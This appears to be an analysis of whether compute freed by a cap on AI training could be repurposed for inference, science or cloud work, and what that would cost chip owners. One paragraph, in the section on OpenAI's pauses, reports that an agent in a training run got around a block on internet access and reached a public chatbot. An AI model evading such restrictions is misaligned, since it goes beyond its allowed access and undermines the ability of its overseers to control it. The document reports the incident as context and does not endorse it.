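The processors, buildings, cooling and most of the power equipment can also be used to serve customers. The power load may even be easier to manage, since requests from thousands of separate users don't make every chip start and stop together.

Inference uses the cluster-wide network less than any other part of the cluster. Within a GB200 rack, each chip can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. Its usual connection to the rest of the cluster is about 18 times slower, but providing even that for 100,000 chips takes a great many switches and optical cables. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B fits in one rack, so it can run without exchanging data with other racks. Larger deployments use some of the wider network. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote in 2025 that it spread each copy of its model over 144 chips to generate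 answers, which is still a tiny part of a frontier cluster. The extra network capacity doesn't make inference worse, but the owner earns nothing from the money spent on it.

Clusters can run short of memory, especially older ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, which leaves room for nine conversations of 100,000 tokens, or about one per chip. The GB200 rack has room for about 500, or seven per chip. An operator can spread the model over several servers or use a model that needs less memory per conversation, as many newer ones do. But an H100 cluster that worked well for training may still serve long conversations at a much higher cost per user than newer machines.

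The owner of a training cluster might save money on backup generators, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut. Customers notice an outage at once, though. A company with several sites can send their requests to another, but a company with only one site would have to add backup power or accept interruptions.

| Part | What happens when it moves to inference |
|---|---|
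| Processors | Carry over, though much of their arithmetic goes unused while models write |
| Memory | Enough in recent racks, often tight in H100 servers |
| Links within a rack or server | Carry over and matter a great deal |
| Cluster-wide network | Mostly more than inference needs |
| Power and cooling | Carry over; a site built without backup may need some |
| Connection to the internet | May need an upgrade, but text takes little bandwidth |

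Switching a cluster from training to serving customers mostly requires software changes. Operators copy the model onto the machines, install the programs that handle requests, and keep customers' data separate from everything else on the cluster. DeepSeek wrote that it used all its inference servers for customers during the day and moved some to research and training each night, when fewer people were online. Over one 24-hour period in February 2025, the number of servers it used for inference averaged 82% of the peak. Under a strict cap on research, the servers freed up at night would have to run work that can wait or sit idle.

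### Training already includes a lot of inference

Training now includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, except that the output goes to the grader instead of a customer.

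Writing the attempts also takes up much of the training time. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so writing is a quarter of the computation. But chips run much less efficiently during writing than during learning. If they reach 10% of their top speed during writing and 40% during learning, writing takes up 57% of the time. If they reach only 5% during writing, it takes up 73%. The developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source program for this kind of training, put the share at about 80%.

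Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how labs put their limited training compute into reinforcement learning because the returns were so high. Epoch expected reinforcement learning compute to grow faster than the total training budget for little more than a year, since it would soon make up most of that budget and could then grow only as fast as the total. Even without further growth, a lab that trains this way has good reason to buy chips with plenty of memory and bandwidth, which are also the chips it needs to serve customers.

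The change also reduces the demands on the network, because machines that generate attempts don't have to pool corrections every few seconds. They receive an updated copy of the model from time to time and send back text and scores. The hardest clusters to convert are therefore older ones built for pre-training alone.

### Does inference have to be near its users?

Some people in the data center industry think training sites are in the wrong places to serve customers. According to Bisnow's *Retrofits Of Older Data Centers Are Not Part Of Developers' AI Playbook*, inference often needs smaller facilities near large cities, with tens of megawatts instead of hundreds. Smarak Bhuyan, a product manager at Google, describes training and inference in the article as "two separate infrastructure profiles." If inference strictly required small sites near cities, a gigawatt campus in the countryside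 would be a poor place for it.

For most uses, the delay caused by distance is too small to matter. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber. Between London and Memphis, roughly 7,000 kilometers apart, a round trip takes about a tenth of a second on real routes. Tokens arrive in a stream, so the user waits for this round trip only once per answer. At 70 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about seven seconds to generate, and the distance adds between 1% and 2% to that time. If the model reasons for half a minute before it answers, users won't notice the added delay.

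Agents that work alone for a long time exchange more messages, because they may run commands on the user's computer and wait for the results. An agent that does this 200 times in an hour would spend about 20 seconds of that hour waiting because of the distance between London and Memphis. Distance doesn't matter for batch work, such as sorting a million documents overnight. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a batch service that allows up to 24 hours for a reply.

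Some products do need nearby machines. People in conversation usually leave gaps of about a fifth of a second between turns, so a delay of a tenth of a second is long for a voice assistant. Delays that short also matter for suggestions that appear while a programmer types and for controlling a robot remotely. Laws that keep certain data within a country can rule out a site abroad, however fast the connection is. These limits would still leave most chat, coding and document work open to a remote cluster.

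Bisnow reports that data centers from a few years ago supplied about 10 kilowatts to each rack of servers, while AI racks now commonly use as much as 200. The people it interviewed said that converting an older hall for AI, whether for training or inference, almost never makes sense, because the power supply, the cooling and even the floors are too weak. Epoch AI puts the server power of a GB200 at 1,833 watts per chip, or about 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72. A hall built for training can already handle that load, unlike most older halls near cities. This advantage may not last, since Nvidia expects later generations to need a megawatt per rack.

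### Chips made for one job

Most AI chips can both train models and serve customers, even if their names suggest otherwise. Amazon called one of its chip lines Trainium and another Inferentia, but in October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Trainium was already handling most of the tokens on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of the electrical power of Anthropic's chip fleet at the end of 2025.

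Some chips are good at either training or serving customers, but not both. The startup Groq designed a processor that keeps the model in a small, very fast memory on the chip itself. It generates answers very quickly, but each chip holds only 230 megabytes. A single copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 1,800 of them, and training it would need 16 times as much memory. Restricting training would not leave these chips idle, since they were never used for it, but they would face new competition from training clusters that switched to serving customers.

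Chips that are good only for training are rare. Any chip that can train a model can also run it, because training includes running the model. But chipmakers are starting to make more specialized chips. In April 2026 Google announced the eighth generation of its AI chips in two versions, one for training and one for inference. The training version can still serve customers, but at a higher cost than the inference version. If other chipmakers follow, clusters built in 2028 will lose more of their value when switched from training to inference than today's would, unless their owners choose the more flexible chips.

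### SpaceX rents out its clusters

The most direct evidence comes from Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built for Grok, its own family of models. The first 100,000 chips were running in September 2024. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and on May 6 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts about 200,000 from the Hopper generation and 30,000 from Blackwell, together equivalent to roughly 280,000 H100s. That is nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month after an initial period at a lower rate. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after a lock-in period. Epoch AI reports the same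 price but says it also covers part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby, so dividing it by the number of chips in Colossus 1 would overstate the hourly rate per chip.

The handover was fast. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic expected access to the chips "within the month" and said they would serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Anthropic badly needed the chips and had been rationing use at busy times of day. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate of 80-fold a year, when Anthropic had planned for tenfold. By June 8, Alderson writes, Anthropic had lifted its peak-hour limits and the shortage at those hours had eased.

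A cluster that one company had built for its own models was apparently serving another company's customers within about a month. There is no public record of how busy the chips were or how many ran customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates the capacity available to each lab, but not how much of it is in use. Anthropic may also have moved customers to Memphis and used the chips this freed elsewhere for research, which a cap would not allow.

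SpaceX had a reason to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble using the site for Grok. It had tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but the delay between them caused problems, which an aging network and a mix of chip generations made worse. Light covers 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. No chatbot user could detect that delay, but chips that have to work in step are far more sensitive to delay and to differences in speed between chips.

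This supports the technical case for repurposing, because a site with serious faults as a training cluster was still worth a great deal for inference. It is weaker evidence about the cost of restraint. SpaceX chose to rent the site out, presumably because that paid better than keeping it for Grok, so there was no loss to measure. A lab that trains successful models on a well-built cluster would give up much more by switching. Colossus 1 had probably also served some of Grok's users, so it may never have been purely a training site.

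SpaceX has since made more deals. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips, which would equal about 280,000 H100s, as much as all of Colossus 1. The startup Reflection AI is paying $150 million a month for a smaller share. The Google deal is weaker evidence of a switch to inference, since the reported terms don't specify what Google will run. Alderson also notes that Google is a major SpaceX shareholder and stood to gain if the deal raised SpaceX's value before its stock market listing.

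Renting is now central to SpaceX's plans. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company intends to have about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, with 3.6 gigawatts already under construction, and they expect it to become the world's largest AI cloud. SpaceX is betting that outside customers will want far more computing than Colossus 1 provides. The 15% cap discussed earlier would have freed seven to eleven times as much computing as that site holds, all at once. Whether anyone would pay for it would depend on demand rather than hardware.

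### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training in 2026, which could have shown what a lab does with chips it may not train on. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25 and resumed training on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

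北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that the pause applied only to internal research, and that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how many chips the pause affected or how they were used during it. OpenAI used some computing for security work, since its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models to attack its own defenses. The rest may have served customers, run permitted research or stood idle.

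OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the attack on Hugging Face, gives a little more detail about the first pause. The company said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while smaller training runs continued. Engineers reviewed the research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources toward safety. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no figure and did not mention moving any chips to customers.

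Neither pause was a fair test of repurposing, because a lab that expects to resume training within days has little reason to prepare a research cluster to serve customers and then change it back. A cap lasting a year would make the effort worthwhile.

The pauses do suggest that safety measures could make a converted cluster less useful for serving customers than the hardware comparison implies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If a rule required the same monitoring for customers' requests, about one in six chips would be used for monitoring. OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from using tools, even when it wasn't training them. If a government imposed restrictions because the newest models were dangerous to run, the freed chips might be limited to running older models, which customers may value less.

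## Could science or ordinary cloud computing use it?

If running AI models didn't use all the freed capacity, owners could offer the rest to scientists or rent it out for ordinary cloud work, such as websites and databases. Scientists could use some of it, depending on which chips it contains, but research programs are far too small to fill it. Ordinary cloud work has little use for AI chips, though it could use the buildings and their power.

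### Three kinds of scientific work

Some scientists train and run neural networks, which generally suit AI chips. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Pangu-Weather forecasts the weather.

AI chips can still be a poor fit for scientific work. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared Nvidia's B200 with the B300, a later chip of the same generation. Eight B200s processed 8.3 samples a second when training the weather model Pangu-Weather, while eight B300s processed only 1.0. The paper attributes the B300's slowness to immature software, which handled the model's many small calculations badly, so the gap may shrink.

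A bigger problem for owners is that scientific models take little computing power to train. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, which is right at the draft treaty's limit. A 15% cap would free at least 4 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they could all work on one job, they would train ESM3 in about 15 minutes.

Other scientists run simulations, which use equations to calculate how a physical system behaves. Many simulations need double precision, and AI chips vary greatly in how well they support it.

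A third group uses programs that run only on ordinary processors (CPUs). *Built for Purpose* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) describes CPUs as versatile chips that mostly handle tasks one after another, while AI chips do thousands of calculations at once. A program gains nothing from an AI chip if each step depends on the one before. Other programs could benefit, but nobody has rewritten them for AI chips.

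### Why rounding matters

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. Single precision uses 32 bits, enough for about 7 decimal digits, and double precision (FP64) uses 64 bits, enough for about 16. Language models work well with 8 bits or fewer per number, because a small error in one parameter hardly affects the output.

Small rounding errors can add up in a simulation. Suppose a simulated reservoir holds 20 million liters and a stream adds one liter at every step. Single-precision numbers of this size are two apart, so the computer can store 20,000,000 and 20,000,002 but nothing in between. It rounds each new total down to 20,000,000. After a million steps the reservoir should hold 21 million liters, but the simulated one still holds 20 million. Double precision can store every whole number of liters up to about 9 quadrillion.

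Some simulations don't need double precision. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses single precision for its daily runs, according to Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*. GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, also uses single precision. Zand and colleagues found that GROMACS ran about twice as fast on four B200s or four B300s as on four H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. But Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates how electrons behave in materials, needs double precision throughout.

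### Are newer AI chips worse for simulation?

The speeds below are theoretical maximums, in trillions of operations per second. The V100 figure comes from slides hosted by ALCF (2021), the computing center at Argonne National Laboratory. The others come from Nvidia's specifications for the A100, H100, B200, B300 and Rubin. Where Nvidia lists the speed of a whole rack, the figure here is that speed divided by the number of chips in the rack.

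| Chip | Year | Double precision, general | Double precision, matrix multiplication | 8-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 7.8 | None |
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 | None |
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2024 | 40 | 40 | 5,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 33 | 17,500 |

General double-precision speed rose fivefold from Nvidia's V100 to its B200. Nvidia then gave up nearly all of that speed in the B300 to make room for more low-precision arithmetic, but restored most of it in Rubin.

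*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports 36.3 trillion double-precision operations per second on a B200 and 18.9 trillion on an H200. Zand and colleagues found that the main calculation in the materials-simulation program Quantum ESPRESSO ran equally fast on those two chips but 16 times slower on a B300. They advise centers that mostly do this kind of work not to buy the B300.

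Memory speed matters as well as arithmetic speed, because many simulations spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of updating each point on a grid from its neighbors, which takes about half an operation per byte of data. The B300's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 4 trillion operations per second, but the chip can perform only 1.3 trillion. Rubin's memory is more than twice as fast, and the chip can do arithmetic quickly enough to keep up with it, so Rubin should be faster than even the B200 on this calculation.

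Unfortunately, the B300 is common. It was already bringing in most of Nvidia's AI revenue in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Four million H100-equivalents would be 1.6 million B300s, with a combined double-precision speed of about 2.2 quintillion operations per second. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the world rankings in 2025, has a theoretical maximum of 2.8 quintillion. Four million actual H100s would reach 136 quintillion. The speed of the real mix would fall between the B300 and H100 figures, and part of that mix would be Google and Amazon chips, which have no double-precision hardware.

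### Emulating double precision

Software can also build double-precision results out of low-precision ones. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, which splits each number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. For example, a machine that multiplies only two-digit numbers can calculate 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the factors into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting the first left by four places and the middle two by two places, then adding all four, gives exactly 7,006,652.

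A double-precision number needs seven or eight 8-bit pieces, so one multiplication turns into as many as 64. A newer version, Ozaki II, calculates with the remainders from dividing by a set of small numbers, then reconstructs the full result from them. With 8-bit integers, it needs about 16 multiplications. That can be worthwhile because the B300 does roughly 250 operations on 8-bit integers in the time it takes to do one in double precision. Ozaki II can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which require more multiplications, but the B300 does over 3,000 of those operations in the same time.

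Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, measured the gain from emulation. They work for AMD, which is about to sell a rival chip with strong double-precision performance, but their results for large matrices favor emulation. A GB300 (the B300 paired with a CPU) multiplied matrices with 32,768 rows and columns at 1.1 trillion operations per second using its own double-precision units, and at 74 trillion using emulation in 8-bit floating point, which is twice the speed of a B200 without emulation.

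Emulation helps much less with small matrices, because splitting and reassembling the numbers takes up most of the time. On a B200, emulation with 8-bit integers was 3.7 times as fast as the native units for matrices of size 16,384, but less than a third as fast for size 1,024. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), who developed the method, also found it slower at the smaller size in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. Emulation also needs much more memory, about 120 gigabytes instead of 37.5 for one very large multiplication.

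Accuracy depends on the data. The scheme puts the numbers in each row or column on a common scale, so it can lose digits when very large and very small numbers appear together. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the same matrices in two mathematically equivalent forms, one with a much wider spread of sizes. The native results matched, while the emulated ones drifted apart as the spread grew. (Emulation did better on repeatability, giving identical results on three kinds of chip where native arithmetic didn't.)

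*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's software protects against lost digits. The software inspects the data, chooses how many pieces to split each number into, and switches to the chip's native double-precision units if emulation would be too inaccurate or too slow. The best speedup on a GB200 was 2.3-fold. The fallback is much less useful on a B300, because its native double-precision units are slow.

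The most serious limit is that the method only multiplies matrices. Of the eleven scientific programs and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, ten did not depend mainly on large matrix multiplications. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Eleven examples are too few to support such a precise figure. In January, Dataconomy reported a less pessimistic estimate from Malaya himself, that 60% to 70% of the work would gain little or nothing.

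Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, thinks emulation could go much further if programmers recast other calculations as matrix multiplications and kept the intermediate results on the chip. This prediction comes from a model, and most of the measurements haven't been made yet. Even in the model, a large three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in simulations, takes 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300, although the B300's memory is fast enough to allow 12.9 milliseconds.

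Emulation probably makes the B300 usable for programs like Quantum ESPRESSO, which multiply a lot of large matrices. Someone would have to rewrite most other programs first, and few research groups would do that for chips they might lose when a pause ends. The big laboratories aren't relying on emulation alone. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's next flagship supercomputer, Discovery, will have full native double precision, according to AMD, which makes its chips. Nvidia (2026) announced that Los Alamos and two other large centers have chosen Rubin.

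### Running a training cluster as a supercomputer

The network in a training data center could be useful for science. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes Fairwater, a Microsoft design that connects hundreds of thousands of chips on one network and draws 450 megawatts. Inference would waste most of that network, but a large simulation could use it because each chip calculates one region of space and has to exchange values with its neighbors at every step. Engineers might have to retune the network, though, because simulations tend to send many short messages, while training sends fewer and larger ones.

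Storage may need more investment. A training cluster mainly reads prepared data and saves copies of the model, whereas a climate simulation can write petabytes of results that researchers will want to keep for years.

Scheduling also differs. An AI lab can give most of a cluster to a few of its own teams. A scientific center divides its machine among hundreds of projects, usually after committees have judged the proposals, and employs specialists who help users adapt their programs. AI clusters have become a little more like these shared machines. Lockwood, who used to design AI clusters at Microsoft, looked at data from a couple of dozen training runs and found that developers now seem to prefer runs of hours or days over runs of months, so operators are used to switching between jobs. They would still have to hire support staff, which could take longer than installing the software.

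### How much could science absorb?

Public science systems are tiny compared with the capacity a cap would free. The table converts them to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, which favors AI systems and is a poor guide to simulation performance.

| System or program | Approximate H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Several thousand in the pilot | Running |
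| El Capitan | 43,000 | Running |
| Lux and Equinox | 50,000 together | Lux running, Equinox in development |
| Solstice | 250,000 | In development |
| Europe's 19 AI factories | Up to 475,000 | Partly planned |
| Europe's five AI gigafactories | At least 500,000 | Planned |
| *Freed by a 15% cap, OpenAI and Anthropic only* | *4 to 6 million* | *January 2027* |

Lux, Equinox and Solstice are part of the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's program to speed up science with AI. Lockwood puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia announced Solstice as a 100,000-chip system. Lux entered the world supercomputer rankings in November, according to ORNL's *The Genesis Mission*. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes Equinox and Solstice as in early development.

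Everything in the table adds up to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, most of which don't exist yet. That is at most a third of what the cap would free from two companies. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

Governments could rent freed chips instead of building these systems. That would save public money and give the owners some income, but it would mostly replace purchases already planned. Even the planned capacity may be hard to fill. Hess and Sieker doubt that Europe has enough demand for gigafactories devoted to frontier models, since it has only one leading AI lab, Mistral. They recommend pooling demand from many smaller users at companies, startups and universities, who would also need software and technical help.

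Scientists would surely find uses for more computing if it were free, but at $2 per chip-hour, 4 million H100-equivalents would cost $70 billion a year. The entire budget of the US National Science Foundation, roughly $9 billion, would cover about half a million of them for a year, with nothing left to fund scientists. The $293 million that the Department of Energy announced for Genesis research in March would cover about 17,000 for a year, and Lockwood believes this wasn't new money.

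Prices would fall if owners were desperate for tenants, but the machines would still cost money to run. If the freed capacity were Blackwell chips, it would draw about 3 gigawatts, and the electricity would cost around $2 billion a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. Drug companies, oil companies and carmakers also pay for simulations and could rent some of the chips. A government could subsidize the rest as a public good. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of the restriction instead of the owners, and would get some research in return.

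### Ordinary cloud computing

A web server or an office program does little arithmetic. It looks up records, follows one of many possible branches and waits for the next request, all of which suit a CPU. An AI chip is fast when it can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once, and most ordinary cloud work doesn't involve that kind of computation.

Databases are a partial exception. Nvidia projects that a GB200 chip can run one important type of query 18 times as fast as a CPU, using software written for the purpose. This could help companies that search huge tables all day, but not a shop that looks up one customer's order at a time.

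AI racks contain CPUs that could run websites well. A GB300 rack has 36, with 2,592 cores in total. But ten ordinary servers with two 128-core processors each would provide about as many cores for a small fraction of the price. An owner who used the rack only for its CPUs would leave almost all of its valuable hardware idle.

The building has better prospects if the owner fills it with different servers. The main difficulty is that ordinary servers use much less power in the same space. At 132 kilowatts per rack, a 100-megawatt hall holds about 750 AI racks. Ordinary racks that draw 10 kilowatts each would use only 7.5 megawatts in the same positions, and it would take 10,000 of them to use all the power. The owner could fit in more racks or choose denser servers, but would probably have to build more floor space to use the whole supply.

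Cooling is the other large job, because AI racks such as the GB300 are fully liquid-cooled, whereas most ordinary servers rely on cold air. The owner would have to install fans and air-handling units, and perhaps chillers. Nvidia lists an inlet temperature of 45°C for its Vera Rubin racks, so a building designed for them may have little equipment for cooling anything below that temperature. Electricians would also have to replace a few hundred heavy power connections with thousands of lighter ones, and add backup power if the training site had none.

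An owner could avoid much of this work by buying liquid-cooled CPU racks. Nvidia sells a rack of Vera CPUs in the same family as its AI racks, and other manufacturers also make liquid-cooled servers. Either way, conversion should be easier than turning an old data center into an AI site, because the floors can already hold more weight, and the grid connection can supply more power, than ordinary servers need.

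The servers would still be a large new expense. If a server draws 1 kilowatt and costs $15,000, filling 100 megawatts takes 100,000 servers and $1.5 billion, before any construction. The owner would also have to find somewhere else for the AI chips. Removing working chips that could earn more by serving AI models would make little sense, so the natural time to convert is when they wear out.

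## Would the freed capacity find paying customers?

Running inference for customers is the best permitted use for most of the freed chips, so their owners' loss depends on how much more inference people would buy, and at what price. Demand for inference has grown very fast this year. The supply of new chips has grown fast too, and a cap on training would make millions more available at once.

### Revenue and shortages

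*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year.

AI chips were scarce in the spring. Rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips nearly doubled, and OpenAI freed some computing capacity by dropping its video generator, Sora, according to the newsletter FutureParty. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion this year while its customers asked for still more.

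Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May, estimates that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and the number of tokens processed about tenfold. The comparison is rough because token counts combine large and small models and prices changed over the period. The same analysis finds that at the end of 2025 Nvidia's newest chips alone could have processed all the world's tokens with a trillion-parameter model, unless most requests were very long. Customers probably faced shortages partly because so many chips were used for research, and a cap would remove most of that competition.

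The shortage may also have been small, since Anthropic lifted its peak-hour limits about a month after renting Colossus 1. A 15% cap in January 2027 would free 14 to 21 times as much computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic alone as Colossus 1 has.

MacCarthy and Klaus think the labs should train less and sell more inference even without a restriction. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends enormous sums on new models for fear of losing customers to the other, even though the improvements keep getting smaller. They also argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses and that revenue comes from inference. As evidence, they cite spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, which leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If they are right, V0 − V1 is small, and a rule that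 stopped every lab at once might even raise profits, because no lab would have to keep training for fear of losing customers to a rival. But they also warn that concentrating on inference may not work as a business strategy.

### Spending ahead of revenue

The best-known case for a coming glut comes from Gartner (2026), which estimated on October 14 that spending through 2030 would total $7 trillion and revenue $3.6 trillion. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports that nearly $1 trillion of the spending falls in 2026 and the rest in the next four years, and that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover it all, including financing costs, and earn a 12% return. On the current path, Gartner does not expect them to reach that return before the end of 2032.

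Gartner predicts rapid growth in demand, but far less than the building plans require. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Starting from $200 billion in 2026, revenue would have to grow by about two thirds every year to total $3.6 trillion by the end of 2030. To total $8.5 trillion, it would have to more than double every year, reaching about $4.7 trillion in 2030.

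Most of the shortfall therefore comes from chips that nobody has bought yet. Freed research chips would make the glut worse if companies kept building as planned, but labs with spare capacity would have good reason to cancel orders.

Chip owners may not receive much of the revenue either. Gartner expects less than half of it to go to companies that own significant AI infrastructure, since most AI firms rent theirs. It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030. 金融界's *Gartner预测：7万亿美元人工智能基础设施到2030年仅能收回约一半投入* (2026) says this is because neoclouds cannot earn back the cost of their chips before the next generation arrives.

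Investors grew more doubtful in the weeks after Gartner's announcement. Shares in CoreWeave, a large neocloud, fell 17%. At the end of October the Nasdaq dropped by more than 900 points in a day. *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* (Vellante, 2026) attributes that drop partly to Amazon's heavy spending and negative cash flow. The $3 trillion crash followed in November, two days after the midterm elections. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory, but MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI shares had been falling for weeks.

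If fear of regulation caused the crash, part of the $3 trillion loss is investors' estimate of what restraint would cost them. If the cause was doubt that customers would ever pay for so many data centers, investors would have lost the money anyway, and the freed chips would enter a weak market. The early slide suggests overinvestment and the date of the crash suggests fear of regulation, so both probably played a part. CoreWeave's shares have since partly recovered.

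Some customers have become more careful. MacCarthy and Klaus report that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from using advanced AI tools because of risk, expense and doubts about productivity. Other companies are moving work to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

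One bank's policy is weak evidence about total demand, but Anthropic's own figures suggest that its growth may have slowed. Its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, or $5.4 billion a month, after growing by about a third every month since January. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. The two figures may measure revenue differently, but if they are comparable, growth almost stopped in August and September.

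Meanwhile, supply keeps rising. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that global capacity for running agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold, because newer machines do more inference per arithmetic operation. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

### What extra supply does to prices

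In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab, a cap raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%, which is 2.7 times as much. If all sellers expanded that much, they would have to cut prices to find enough buyers.

How far prices would fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut increases the quantity sold by about 1%. With an elasticity of 2, it increases the quantity by about 2%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, then

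new price / old price = (new quantity / old quantity)^(−1/ε).

The table applies this formula to a rise in supply from 19 units to 51.

| Elasticity | New price, as a share of the old | Total revenue, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 78% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 139% |
| 2 | 61% | 164% |

With an elasticity of 1, the freed chips bring the industry no extra revenue. They earn money for whoever runs them, but only by lowering what every other chip earns. Sellers as a group would be slightly worse off, since the extra chips use electricity.

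Customers, though, would get 2.7 times as much inference for the same total payment. The total they would have been willing to pay for the extra units is the old revenue multiplied by the natural logarithm of 51/19, which is 0.99. The extra inference would thus be worth about as much to customers as the industry's current revenue, even though sellers would earn nothing more by providing it. Chip owners can therefore lose a lot of money even when little computing goes to waste.

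### How sensitive are buyers to price?

The best estimates come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many providers. The paper looks at providers that sell the same open-weight model at different prices, and compares each provider's daily sales as prices changed. Comparing different models would be misleading because the more expensive ones are usually better. The paper's two most careful estimates of the elasticity are 1.08 and 1.11. Given the statistical uncertainty, the second could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.5.

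The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because some of the business a provider gains by cutting its price comes from other providers of the same model. If all providers cut prices together, as they would after a cap, they can't take customers from one another. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. Their data exclude closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whose prices hardly vary between providers.

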